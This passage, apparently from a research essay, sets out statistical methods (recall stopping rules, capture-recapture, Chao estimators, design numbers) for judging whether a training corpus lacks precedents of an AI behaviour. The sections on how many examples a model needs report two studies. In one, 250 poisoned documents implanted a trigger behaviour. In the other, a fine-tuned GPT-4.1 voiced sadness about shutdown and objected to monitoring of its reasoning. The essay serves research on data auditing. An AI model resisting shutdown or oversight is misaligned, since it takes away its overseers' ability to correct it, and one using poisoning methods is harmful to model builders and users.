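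Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that the same bias affects rules based on recall. Suppose every document in a collection is relevant and the reviewers want to find half of them. They secretly mark ten random documents and stop when they have found five of the ten. On average, the fifth marked document lies 5/11 of the way through the collection, so average recall is about 45%, not 50%. It falls short because the reviewers stop as soon as the estimate reaches 50%, which sometimes happens early by luck.

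Their solution is to fix a stricter stopping point in advance. Reviewers draw a random sample of relevant documents and stop only when the review has found a set number of them. To be 95% confident of at least 80% recall, they must find all 14 of 14, 28 of 30, 45 of 50 or 380 of 457. In the first case, if recall were only 80%, the chance of having found all 14 would be 0.8^14, or 4.4%. The guarantee holds however the review chose its documents, provided that the sample was labelled correctly. A larger sample often reduces the total reviewing work, because reviewers who have to find every sampled document may end up reading most of the collection to reach the last one.

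Researchers looking for rare precedents cannot easily draw such a sample, because at a prevalence of one in ten million they would have to read about 140 million random documents to find 14. *Confirming Recall Adequacy* (Dimm, 2017) proposes an unbiased test in several stages that needs much less reading than a standard recall estimate, but even its best case would require reading about 250 million documents at that prevalence. Researchers could instead plant 14 passages in the corpus and read down a ranked list until they have seen all of them. They could then be 95% confident of having passed at least 80% of the precedents that are as easy to find as the planted passages.

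Repeated testing is also a problem for the 2026 proposal to train a model on text without any mention of consciousness. The builders of the filter might sample the filtered text, find a mention, fix the filter and sample again until they find nothing. They should draw a fresh sample each time, decide beforehand how many rounds to allow, and divide the 5% risk of error among them. With ten rounds, each would have a 0.5% risk and need a sample about 77% larger than a single round at 5%.

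One precedent in the sample refutes the claim that there are none, so researchers who find a borderline passage may be tempted to decide that it doesn't count, tighten their definition and draw a new sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require auditors to fix both the search and the audit rule before looking at any labels. The definition of a precedent needs to be fixed by then too.

### Do the missed documents contain anything new?

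Roitblat (2020), in *FOMO*, argues that lawyers worry too much about low recall, because they need information and the same facts tend to appear in many documents. If a search has found most of the relevant documents, the rest will probably repeat what is already known.

Roitblat models a search that found 100,000 relevant documents and missed 25,000, a recall of 80%. If a topic does not occur in the 100,000, the 95% upper bound on its share of relevant documents is about 1 in 33,000. A topic that common has a 53% chance of occurring among the 25,000 missed documents. Roitblat multiplies this by the 5% chance that the topic would be absent from the 100,000 found, and concludes that the missed documents will contain a new topic in about 2.6% of cases or fewer.

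A rarer topic can have a higher chance than this of appearing only in the missed documents. Although it is less likely to be in them, it is much more likely to be absent from the found ones. Under the same assumptions, the chance for a single topic peaks at about 8%, at a share of roughly 1 in 112,000. If there were ten such topics, the chance that at least one would appear only in the missed documents would be about 57%.

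Roitblat also tested the idea on two datasets. The first was 1,676 messages containing microaggressions, which a topic-modelling program had sorted into 100 topics. A classifier found 81% of the messages, and these covered all 100 topics. The second was almost 12 million web pages with labels from 64 categories. He shuffled the pages 2,000 times, and in 95% of the shuffles, the first 18.4% of the pages included all 64 categories.

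The results are convincing for topics of that size, but neither dataset contained a topic with only one document. The rarest topic in the messages occurred in about four messages, and the rarest web category in about 17 pages. If a search misses 19% of messages at random, its chance of missing all four is about 0.1%. The chance of missing a fact that occurs in only one document is one minus recall, or 20% in Roitblat's model. With ten such facts, the search would have an 89% chance of missing at least one.

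Lawyers often ask Roitblat about the "smoking gun", the one document that could decide a case. He replies that it can be treated as a rare topic of its own, and that he sees no reason why such documents should be harder to find than others. But in the STAIRS experiment, the people who might have been to blame for the accident were the ones who avoided the word "accident", so the most damaging documents may well have been among the hardest to find. Roitblat also takes the lawyers' satisfaction in that experiment as a sign that 20% recall can be enough. But they were satisfied because they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, a level they had said was essential.

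Roitblat's argument fits some questions about training data. If a search has found thousands of passages in which machines describe their feelings, another thousand may add little to what a model could have learned. The argument fails for kinds of precedent that the search is bad at finding, such as fictional scenes, because his model assumes that the search misses every kind equally often. The argument also needs a large set of relevant documents that the search has already found. If the search found no precedents, his formula puts no limit on what the missed ones might contain.

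## Can independent searches reveal what all of them missed?

A random sample rarely includes a rare precedent, but a search may find several. Researchers can then run a second search and compare the results. The larger the share of the second search's results that the first had already found, the fewer passages both probably missed. Ecologists call this method *capture-recapture*, because they catch some animals, mark and release them, and then count the marked ones in a second catch. Webster and Kemp (2013), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen, who estimated the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord in 1896, and to Lincoln, who independently developed it in 1930 to count waterfowl.

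### Two searches

Suppose search A finds 40 precedents and search B finds 30, with 24 in common. B therefore found 24 of A's 40, or 60%. If A's 40 are no easier for B to find than any others, B found about 60% of all the precedents, and the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50. In general,

N ≈ (A × B) / both

The two searches found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different precedents, so they missed about 4. Their combined recall was 46 / 50, or 92%.

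If the searches have nothing in common, the formula divides by zero. In 1951 Chapman proposed a correction that avoids this:

N ≈ (A + 1)(B + 1) / (both + 1) − 1

In the example, this gives 41 × 31 / 25 − 1 = 49.8, almost the same as before. The correction matters more when the counts are small. If A finds three precedents and B finds two different ones, the estimated total is 11.

Unlike an animal population, a corpus stays the same between searches, but researchers have to check the results before they count them. If 8 of the 16 passages that only A returned turned out not to be precedents, the estimated total would fall from 50 to 40. Researchers also have to decide when two results are the same. Text is often copied between web pages, and if A returns one copy of a passage and B another, counting them as two precedents makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. Loe and Jensen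 (2018), in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture*, had to correct for a similar problem, because academic search engines sometimes list the preprint and the journal version of a paper separately.

### How far off could the estimate be?

Webster and Kemp used Bayes' theorem to work out the uncertainty. They imagined an urn with N white balls. A draws 40, paints them yellow and puts them back. B then draws 30, and the overlap is the number of yellow balls among them. For any value of N, a standard formula gives the probability of drawing exactly 24 yellow balls. That probability is about 14 times higher for N = 50 than for N = 60.

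To turn these probabilities into an estimate, they need priors. They assume that every total was equally likely before the searches, and that each search's recall was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The average number of missed items is then approximately

(A − both + 1)(B − both + 1) / both

For the example, this is 17 × 7 / 24, or about 5, with a standard deviation of 3.4. Under these assumptions, there is about a 95% chance that the searches missed no more than 11 precedents.

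Webster and Kemp applied their formula to a medical literature review in which one author had found 177 relevant papers and another 265, with 171 in common. They estimated that the two had missed about 4 papers beyond the 271 they found, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The estimate is much less certain when the overlap is small. For two published lists with 21 and 19 entries and only one in common, Chapman's correction gives a total of 219, while Webster and Kemp's formula gives 438 with no finite standard deviation.

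### Three or more searches

With several searches, researchers can count the precedents that exactly one search found, f₁, and those that exactly two searches found, f₂. If f₁ is large compared with f₂, there are probably many that no search found. Anne Chao turned this idea into a formula in 1987, and Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, review its later uses. The number of unseen items is at least about

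f₁² / (2 f₂)

The derivation allows some precedents to be easier to find than others. Suppose there are T searches, and each has the same probability pᵢ of finding precedent i. The expected numbers of precedents that no search, one search and two searches find are

- f₀: the sum of (1 − pᵢ)^T
- f₁: the sum of T pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(T−1)
- f₂: the sum of T(T − 1)/2 × pᵢ² (1 − pᵢ)^(T−2)

For each precedent, the term in f₁ is a constant times the square root of the product of the terms in f₀ and f₂. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum of such square roots, and the teaching page *deriving the chao1 estimator for species richness* uses it to show that

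f₀ ≥ ((T − 1) / T) × f₁² / (2 f₂)

With many searches, the first factor is close to 1, so people usually leave it out. If all precedents are equally easy to find, the two sides are equal. If some are harder to find than others, the true number of unseen precedents is higher than the formula gives.

The bound holds for expected numbers, so chance can push an estimate above the true value. It also assumes the searches have equal recall. In the example with searches A and B, f₁ is 22 and f₂ is 24, so the formula with T = 2 gives about 5 unseen precedents. The two-search formula gave 4 because it allows for A having better recall than B.

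### How well the estimates have worked

In *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) used Chao's formula to decide when a reviewer could stop reading. Five programs took turns suggesting documents to a simulated reviewer. Four were classifiers that learned from the reviewer's labels, and the fifth chose documents at random.

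In one run, the collection had 2,481 papers, of which 120 were relevant. After 500 papers the programs had found 92 relevant ones. Of these, one program alone had found 40, two had found 33, three had found 17 and four had found 2. The estimated total was

92 + 40² / (2 × 33) ≈ 116

with a 95% interval from 103 to 145. Including the factor for five searches would lower the estimate to 111.

Bron and colleagues then simulated reviews of 94 collections, 30 times each. The table compares two versions of their rule with two other methods. One version stopped when Chao's estimate implied 95% recall, and the cautious version waited until the upper end of the estimate's interval also implied 95%. The sampling method is a cautious version of the one Li and Kanoulas proposed. The "budget" method mainly considers how quickly relevant documents are still turning up, without a recall target or an estimate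 of the total.

| Stopping rule | Documents read | Average recall | Runs with at least 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao's estimate | 23% | 84% | 10% |
| Chao's estimate, cautious | 40% | 95.9% | 70% |
| Sampling method, cautious | 74% | 98.2% | 89% |
| Budget method | 35% | 97.0% | 76% |

The first rule usually stopped too early, as expected from a formula that gives a lower bound. The cautious rule did much better on average but still fell short in 30% of runs, which suggests that its intervals were too narrow or too low. It was also open to bias from repeated testing, because it was checked after every ten documents and could stop the review at any check. All four classifiers used counts of the same words, at most 3,000, so a relevant document with unusual vocabulary could rank low with every classifier.

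Every collection had at least ten relevant documents, and each simulated review began with five of them. The results therefore provide little evidence about searches for something that may not exist.

Two other studies compared estimates with lists compiled from more sources. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) covers deaths from work accidents in Norway between 2000 and 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the mortality register 141, with 98 in common, which gives an estimate of 246 deaths in total. Together the two registers had 214 different deaths, so the estimate implies that they missed 32. When the researchers added two registers of compensation claims, they found exactly 32 more.

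The four registers recorded 246 deaths, but the true number could be higher. Pairing the labour inspectorate with the public compensation register instead gave an estimate of 265. Chao's formula, applied to the overlaps among all four registers, suggests about 12 further deaths, although the registers were not equally complete.

Loe and Jensen compared two 2007 reviews of methods for finding communities in networks. One cited 43 relevant papers and the other 55, with 20 in common, so they estimated that there were 118 in total, plus or minus 14. A longer review in 2010 cited 112 papers from before 2008, which is close to the estimate. But Fortunato, who wrote it, had also co-written one of the 2007 reviews. He probably knew much the same literature both times, and the 2010 review may have left out papers too.

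### Searches that miss the same passages

All these estimates depend on the searches missing different things. The table applies the two-search formula to four invented cases. Each case has 100 precedents, and the counts are expected averages.

| Chance of finding each precedent | Each search finds | Both find | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all 100, in both searches | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
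| 90% for half and 10% for the rest, in both searches | 50 | 41 | 2 | 41 |
| 80% for half and zero for the rest, in both searches | 40 | 32 | 2 | 52 |
| 90% for half and 10% for the rest, with the halves swapped in the second search | 50 | 9 | 187 | 9 |

In the second case, neither search influences the other, and they overlap too much only because the same precedents are easy for both to find. The estimated combined recall is 97%, but the true figure is 59%. In the third case, neither search can find some of the precedents, perhaps because they are in German and both searches use English keywords. There could be a million of these without changing the counts or the estimate.

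In the last case, one search might work well in English and the other in German. Together they miss fewer precedents than in any other case, but the formula gives the highest estimate of how many they missed. Overestimating is at least a cautious mistake for someone who wants to claim that few precedents remain.

Searches of a training corpus could easily share weaknesses. Two teams might use the same index, the same embedding model or the same language model as judge. Even if they use different tools, both teams may have learned what a precedent looks like from the same examples. Running one deterministic tool twice would produce complete overlap and an estimate that it missed nothing.

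Ewald (2022) examined 265 references that literature searches had missed even though the databases contained them. Of these, 30% had no abstract, compared with 11% of the references the searches found. The missed references were also older. A record without an abstract gives any keyword search less text to match, so a second keyword search would probably miss many of the same records.

Pollo, Lagisz and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution*, compared 41 meta-analyses of sexual signals, such as bright plumage. The meta-analyses asked similar questions, so the researchers could check whether one left out a study that another used. On average, each missed at least 10% of the studies it should have included. This is a minimum because the comparison could not detect a study that all 41 missed. The researchers note that authors often leave some results out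 of the title, abstract and keywords, which would make a study hard for everyone to find.

It helps to choose searches that work in very different ways. In *Use of the capture-recapture technique* (1996), Webster and Kemp compared a database search for clinical trials in one journal with a hand search, which can find trials that the database has described badly. The two searches found 150 and 123 trials, with 115 in common, and Webster and Kemp estimate that about 3 were missing from both. In *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (2019), Marshall, Marshall and colleagues matched studies to database records in several ways and estimated from the overlap that they had found 98.8% of the matches. More than one of these methods could have missed a study with a badly garbled citation, so the true figure may be lower.

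For a training corpus, the closest equivalent to a search by hand might be a literary scholar's list of stories.

Researchers can also try to estimate the dependence between searches, but two searches do not provide enough information. They produce three counts (items found only by A, only by B, and by both), but there are four unknowns: the total, the recall of each search, and the dependence between them. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for such estimates, explains that some assumption about dependence is therefore necessary. Three searches produce seven counts, which are enough to estimate the dependence within each pair if researchers assume no further dependence among all three.

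The researchers could also make a separate estimate for each stratum. In the second case in the table, this would correctly give 50 precedents in each half. But they would have to know which precedents were hard to find, and in the hard stratum the two searches would share only half a precedent on average.

### Different totals, the same data

If we don't know how precedents differ in their chance of being found, adding more precedents to the sample does not solve the problem of estimating how many all the searches missed. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that reasonable models can predict essentially the same observations from populations of very different sizes.

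*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) compares two imagined populations, each searched six times. In the first, an item's chance of turning up in any one search is equally likely to be any value from 0.85% to 76%. The second has three kinds of item, with chances of 16%, 45% and 69%. In both populations, exactly the same shares of the found items turn up once (23.1%), twice (22.9%), three times (21.7%), and so on. Yet for every 100 items found, the searches miss 22 in the first population and 15 in the second.

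The reason is that six searches give only six counts, the numbers of items found once, twice and so on up to six times, while the differences between items can follow infinitely many patterns. In a second example, with five searches, Link compared two standard curves for these differences. The curves predicted such similar data that only an enormous sample could distinguish them, but one implied 83 unseen items per 100 seen and the other implied 156.

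Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini replied in *On identifiability in capture-recapture models* that the data do determine the total within commonly used families of curves. Link had already accepted this for some families, but objected that researchers rarely have a reason to choose one family over another. The figures of 83 and 156 come from two different families. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) still describes a need for plausible, easily interpreted assumptions, and warns that treating all items as equally easy to find can bias the total "in arbitrary ways".

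A lower bound needs weaker assumptions. *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) shows that one kind of estimate that assumes no particular curve converges to the sharpest lower bound the data can support. A claim of absence needs an upper bound, which the data cannot supply without assumptions about the hardest items to find.

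Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, suggest estimating only the number of items whose chance of turning up in at least one search is above a stated threshold. They show that the average error can be infinite for an estimate of the whole population, even if every chance from 0 to 100% is equally common, but is always finite with a threshold. A team could then report, for instance, that about 50 precedents each had at least a 10% chance of being found by its searches. The choice of model would still matter, as it did in Link's first example, where every item had at least a 5% chance of turning up. The estimate would also leave out precedents that the searches were almost certain to miss.

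### When every search finds nothing

If both searches find nothing, the two-search formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. All three counts are zero whether the searches are excellent and the corpus has no precedents, or the searches are useless and the corpus is full of them.

The improved formulas hide this problem. Chapman's correction gives 1 × 1 / 1 − 1 = 0, as if the searches had shown there were no precedents. The version of Chao's formula for when f₂ is zero, f₁(f₁ − 1) / 2, also gives zero.

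Webster and Kemp's method can produce an even more misleading answer. When both searches find nothing, the probability of each total N is proportional to its prior probability divided by (N + 1)². If every total was equally likely beforehand, there is a 61% chance that the corpus contains no precedents and a 99.8% chance that it contains fewer than 250. The method would give the same result if both searches had found nothing because the teams misspelt their keywords. A third search that found nothing would raise the probability of no precedents from 61% to 83%.

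These numbers come entirely from the priors. If a search's recall is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, its chance of missing all of N precedents is 1 / (N + 1), so a search that finds nothing counts as strong evidence that N is small. Two such searches count as two independent pieces of evidence, but someone looking for passages about machine curiosity may have good reason to think both searches have low recall for the same kinds of passage, such as fictional scenes. Webster and Kemp caution that their estimates require a suitable prior when the overlap is too small.

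### Borrowing recall from near-precedents

Researchers who find no precedents may still find many passages that come close. For example, researchers looking for a machine that describes what its curiosity feels like might find only passages in which a machine says it wants to know something. These *near-precedents* meet part of the definition, and there may be enough of them to compare the searches.

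Say search A returns 400 near-precedents and search B returns 300, with 240 in common. The estimated recall is 80% for A and 60% for B, so the chance that both miss a near-precedent is 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. If real precedents are as easy to find as near-precedents, the chance that both searches miss a single precedent would also be 8%, and the chance that they miss two would be about 0.6%. The near-precedents are real text, unlike planted passages.

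This calculation has the same problems as the two-search formula, so the 8% is too low if the searches share a weakness. It also works only if the researchers use the same searches to find near-precedents as to find precedents. If they broaden their keywords to collect more near-precedents, they measure the recall of a different search. The judges also apply a looser definition to near-precedents, so the result does not show how often they would wrongly reject a passage under the strict definition.

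The most doubtful assumption is that recall is the same for both classes. Kastner, Straus and colleagues used capture-recapture at two stages of a systematic review. At the title-and-abstract stage, the team had found 1,246 of an estimated 1,838 potentially relevant articles, or 68%. At the full-text stage, it had found 42 of an estimated 49 relevant articles, or 86%. Here, applying the looser class's recall to the stricter class would have given too low a figure, although 49 is a small total and both percentages are estimates.

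For precedents, the error is more likely to go the other way, because the searches have already failed to find any. Suppose only one precedent exists, and before searching, the researchers think it is equally likely to be one of two kinds. The first kind is as easy to find as the near-precedents, with an 8% chance that both searches miss it. Each search finds the second kind only 10% of the time, with an 81% chance that both miss it. After both searches find nothing, the second kind is about ten times as likely as the first. Any remaining precedents are therefore probably harder to find than the passages the researchers used to measure recall.

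Researchers can partly check for this by grouping the near-precedents by how close they come to the definition and estimating recall for each group. If the searches find 92% of the passages in which a machine wants information, 80% of those in which it calls itself curious and 60% of those in which it compares its curiosity with a person's, recall for real precedents is probably below 60%. If recall is the same in every group, the assumption becomes more plausible, but recall could still drop for passages that meet the full definition.

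## How many precedents must a search be able to rule out?

Suppose a search with an estimated recall of 90%, based on planted tests, finds no precedents. If the corpus contained exactly one, the search would have a 10% chance of missing it, so the researchers cannot claim with 95% confidence that there are none. A claim that there are fewer than 50 is much easier to support, and it may be enough if a model could not have learned the behaviour from so few.

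The *design number* is the smallest number of precedents that researchers want a search to rule out. They should choose it before they search, as vets do when they survey animals for a disease, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick whatever number their results exclude. The design number should be no larger than the number of examples a model needs to learn the behaviour.

### How many examples a model needs

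In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) implanted an artificial behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. This took 250 documents at every size, and 100 were too few, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

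Using 250 as the design number for every behaviour would be risky. The implanted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, which no ordinary text teaches. A model that describes its own curiosity can draw on all the text about curious people in its training corpus, so it might need fewer examples. But the 250 documents all showed the same pattern, and a model might need more examples if they were scattered passages by different writers.

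Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, measured how much other text can help a model learn to use zero as a number. They trained models about the size of GPT-2 on addition and subtraction problems in which zero appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. The models failed on problems that used zero as a number, but improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples. Models first trained on ordinary English, without numerals or mathematical symbols, needed about half as many. The filter kept number words, so the English may still have contained the word "zero". When the researchers held out a different digit, the models handled it without any examples.

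How many examples a model needs also depends on the complexity of what it has to learn. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) reports that a small model learned a simple rule from a few hundred examples, but needed about ten times as many for a more complex one.

For facts there is no clear threshold. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM correctly answered 25% of trivia questions when its training data contained about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained about 10,000. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. In a sample of 300, a third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, so ten relevant documents may include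 about three useful ones.

A model's opinions can also shift gradually. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), a small model's preference for one side of a comparison rose from 55.3% to 58.3% when text favouring that side made up 0.001% of its training tokens, and to 73.9% at 0.1%. Instruction training removed more than half of the larger shift, and models at least ten times bigger kept less than 15% of it. A chatbot may therefore need more precedents in its pretraining data than a base model does to show the same behaviour.

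Examples can have a stronger effect in later stages of training than in pretraining. In *Consciousness Cluster*, 600 fine-tuning examples made GPT-4.1 say it was conscious, which it normally denies. The experiment does not show whether 100 would have been enough. In Šekrst's study, the pretraining text probably held hundreds of copies of a chatbot's stock phrase, but the phrase became the model's default only after training on the instruction data. A team could reasonably set a lower design number for post-training data than for pretraining data.

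None of these experiments taught a model a general behaviour with fewer than tens of examples, so ten seems a defensible design number for a behaviour that builds on ordinary text. Most of the models were small by current standards, though, and larger ones might need fewer examples. For a behaviour that resembles nothing else in the corpus, a team could argue for a number closer to 100, because 100 documents were too few in the experiment by Souly and colleagues.

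### Copies and independent passages

Ten copies of one passage and ten passages by different writers both count as ten precedents, but they differ in what a model learns from them and in how likely a search is to miss all ten.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted test questions, biographies and other texts into training data up to 256 times each. A single copy of a test question raised the model's accuracy on that question in three of the tests, but accuracy on other questions from the same test improved little or not at all. One precedent might similarly teach a model to repeat a sentence about curiosity without teaching it to talk about curiosity in general.

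The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. In a separate experiment, the final model showed no measurable memory of texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. The first result differs from Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of ordinary text made little difference. They measured the response to a particular phrase, while the other study measured memory for particular texts, and it isn't clear which is the better guide to self-description.

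Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed how much varied wording can matter. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then trained it to answer questions about half of them and tested it on the other half. It answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly when its training data had one biography of each person, repeated hundreds of times, and 96.6% when the data had five biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order.

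Varied wording in the training data does not always help. In the *Hubble* experiments, a model trained on reworded biographies could answer questions about the people in them, but a model trained on reworded test questions still failed the original questions.

Near-copies of a passage can affect a model almost as much as exact copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted 100-token passages into a model's fine-tuning data and tried to tell from the model's predictions which passages it had seen. Their scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect identification. A single copy gave 0.59, ten exact copies gave 0.90, and ten versions with four tokens changed gave 0.87. In The Pile, almost 30% of the duplicated passages they examined also had at least one near-copy that differed by no more than four tokens, so counting only exact copies can greatly underestimate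 how many precedents a passage has.

Copies matter less for a search. Suppose 250 websites carry the same short story about a curious machine, and the search has a 90% chance of recognising a story of this kind. It will find all 250 copies or none of them, so there is a 10% chance that it misses them all. If 250 writers had each written their own story, the chance of missing every one would be negligible, provided the search's misses were independent. Researchers therefore need both the design number, which is the number of documents a model reads, and the number of separate chances to find one, which is used to calculate what a search can rule out.

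### Passages that each show part of the behaviour

A model may also learn a behaviour from passages that do not show all of it. After fine-tuning on 600 examples that did not mention being shut down, GPT-4.1 sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also objected to people monitoring its reasoning. A search of the fine-tuning data for these attitudes would have found no precedents. One reader commented that the attitudes follow from the widespread view that conscious beings deserve moral consideration, which would have appeared many times in the model's pretraining data.

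When Allen-Zhu and Li included varied biographies of only some people in the training data, the model also became better at answering questions about the rest, who still had one biography each. So a single precedent may have little effect in one corpus and a large effect in another that contains many passages on related subjects.

There is no obvious way to count such passages. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. The model's share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions for which they had written no documents. The documents clearly taught the model something about those questions, but a researcher could not say how many of them count as precedents for any one answer.

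Developers can measure the combined effect of the passages by retraining without them. Kandpal and colleagues did this for a sample of trivia questions, which meant removing about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and only slightly on those that had few. Each training run in the study by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on a top-end AI chip, so few teams can test many behaviours this way. A design number can only cover passages that show enough of the behaviour to meet the written definition. Even if a search rules out ten such passages, the model could still have assembled the behaviour from thousands of fragments.

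### What a search that finds nothing rules out

Suppose the corpus contains N precedents, and the search finds each one with probability r, independently of the others. It misses any one of them with probability 1 − r, so it misses all of them with probability

(1 − r)^N

The *search sensitivity* is the chance of finding at least one if N is the design number, which is 1 − (1 − r)^N. A search that finds nothing rules out N precedents at 95% confidence if the chance of missing them all is no more than 5%. Taking logarithms gives

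N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

A search with 90% recall has a 10% chance of missing a single precedent, which is too high to rule one out. It has a 1% chance of missing both if there are two, so it rules out two or more. A search with 50% recall has a 6.25% chance of missing all of them if there are four and a 3.1% chance if there are five, so it rules out five or more.

| Recall | Smallest number ruled out |
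|---|---|
| 99% | 1 |
| 90% | 2 |
| 65% | 3 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Ruling out a single precedent requires a recall of 95%, ruling out ten requires 26%, and ruling out 250 requires only 1.2%. If the formula held, even a poor search could rule out 250 precedents.

The answer can depend heavily on the estimate of recall. In the earlier planted-test example, recall for fictional scenes was estimated at 10%, with an interval from 3% to 26%. If recall is 10%, the search can rule out 29 or more fictional scenes, but if it is 3%, the search can rule out only 99 or more.

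Ecologists use the same formula to relate the number of birds at a site to the chance of detecting the species there. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* explains that the model assumes every bird is equally easy to detect. The formula can still give a cautious estimate when precedents differ in how easy they are to find. If a search finds one precedent 99% of the time and another 5% of the time, the chance of missing both is 0.01 × 0.95, or about 1%, while the formula with the average recall of 52% gives 23%. The formula becomes unreliable when the precedents are all of the same kind and nobody knows which kind.

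### When precedents are alike

Suppose the researchers think there is an 80% chance that any precedents are direct statements, which the search finds 99% of the time. They think there is a 20% chance that any precedents are all fictional scenes, which it finds 5% of the time. Average recall is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.802

At this recall, the formula rules out two or more precedents. But the chance of missing all N is really

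0.8 × 0.01^N + 0.2 × 0.95^N

The first term soon becomes negligible, but the second shrinks slowly.

| Number of precedents | Chance of missing all, from average recall | Chance of missing all, if they share a kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 15.5% |
| 10 | less than 0.0001% | 12.0% |
| 27 | practically zero | 5.01% |
| 28 | practically zero | 4.8% |

The search rules out 28 or more precedents, but not as few as two. With a design number of ten, it would fail because it would have a 12% chance of missing all ten.

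Average recall would give the right answer if each precedent independently had a 20% chance of being a fictional scene. Five precedents would then almost certainly include a direct statement, which the search would probably find. But if all five are of the same kind, whether the search finds one is a good guide to whether it will find the others. Precedents could easily be alike in this way. For example, a single fan community might have written most of the stories in which a machine describes its curiosity, all in the same language and with the same conventions.

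The same effect appears when software engineers have several teams write the same program in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson showed in 1986 that independently written programs do not fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone. Mathematically, running several programs on one input of unknown difficulty is like running one search for several precedents of the same unknown kind. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found the same problem in 48 programs written by AI agents, with 429 cases of programs failing together where independence would predict about 115.

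#### Kinds that the search never finds

If the search can never find fictional scenes, the chance of missing all N precedents becomes

0.8 × 0.01^N + 0.2

The probability that the search finds nothing never falls below 20%, however many precedents exist, so the search cannot rule out even a million at 95% confidence. It could miss every precedent if the judges' instructions exclude fiction or if the searched collection leaves out the post-training data that contains them all. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a similar failure in a satellite catalogue. Two checks on the data used the same table of status codes, so they could not disagree about what a code meant, however many satellites they covered.

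The result depends heavily on the probability that the researchers give to such a blind spot. At 4%, the chance of missing a single precedent is 0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04, or just under 5%, so the search rules out even one. At 6%, it cannot rule out any number of precedents. Nobody can measure this probability to within two percentage points, because it is a judgement about texts that nobody has found. The researchers could instead report the chance of missing all N precedents for several values of this probability, so that readers can use the value they find plausible.

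#### Why a correlation is not enough

Estimating how strongly the search's successes and failures are correlated might help correct for the problem. Ecologists have tried this with manatees, which may surface or stay underwater at the same time, so observers see or miss several at once. Martin, Royle and colleagues (2011), in *Accounting for non-independent detection when estimating abundance of organisms*, found that standard models that ignore this correlation overestimate the number of animals. *Monitoring abundance of aggregated animals (Florida manatees) using an unmanned aerial system* describes a model in which the chance of detection follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average chance of detection is α / (α + β), and the correlation between detections is 1 / (α + β + 1).

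In the example with direct statements and fictional scenes, the correlation is about 0.89. With a beta curve that has this correlation and the same average recall of 80%, the search could rule out only about 700,000 or more precedents, instead of 28 or more. The curve allows for kinds of precedent that the search finds only once in a million times, while the example assumes a recall of 5% for the hardest kind. Because the average and the correlation are the same in both cases, researchers can't use them to work out how many precedents might remain without knowing the recall for the hardest kinds.

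#### Using the hardest kind

Researchers who don't want to guess how likely each kind is can use the lowest recall for any kind. In the example this is 5%, which lets them rule out 59 or more precedents whatever the mixture of kinds. This assumes that no kind is harder to find and that the search finds each precedent of the hardest kind independently. The threshold is about twice the 28 that the 80% and 20% guesses gave.

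A large design number makes this approach practical. To rule out 250 precedents, the search needs a recall of only 1.2% for the hardest kind. Finding 3 of 30 planted fictional scenes is enough, since even the lower end of the interval for recall is 3%. If the search had found none of the 30, its recall for fictional scenes could be anywhere from zero to about 10%, and the researchers could not rule out any number of such precedents, however large.

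## What should a claim of absence state, and how can it go wrong?

A country can sell live animals more easily if it can show that it is free of a cattle disease, but its vets cannot test every cow. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, describe four decades of work on what vets can claim about a disease's absence after testing some animals and finding no cases. Almost every part of these methods carries over to searching a training corpus, and so do the mistakes people have made with them.

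### How vets show that a country is free of a disease

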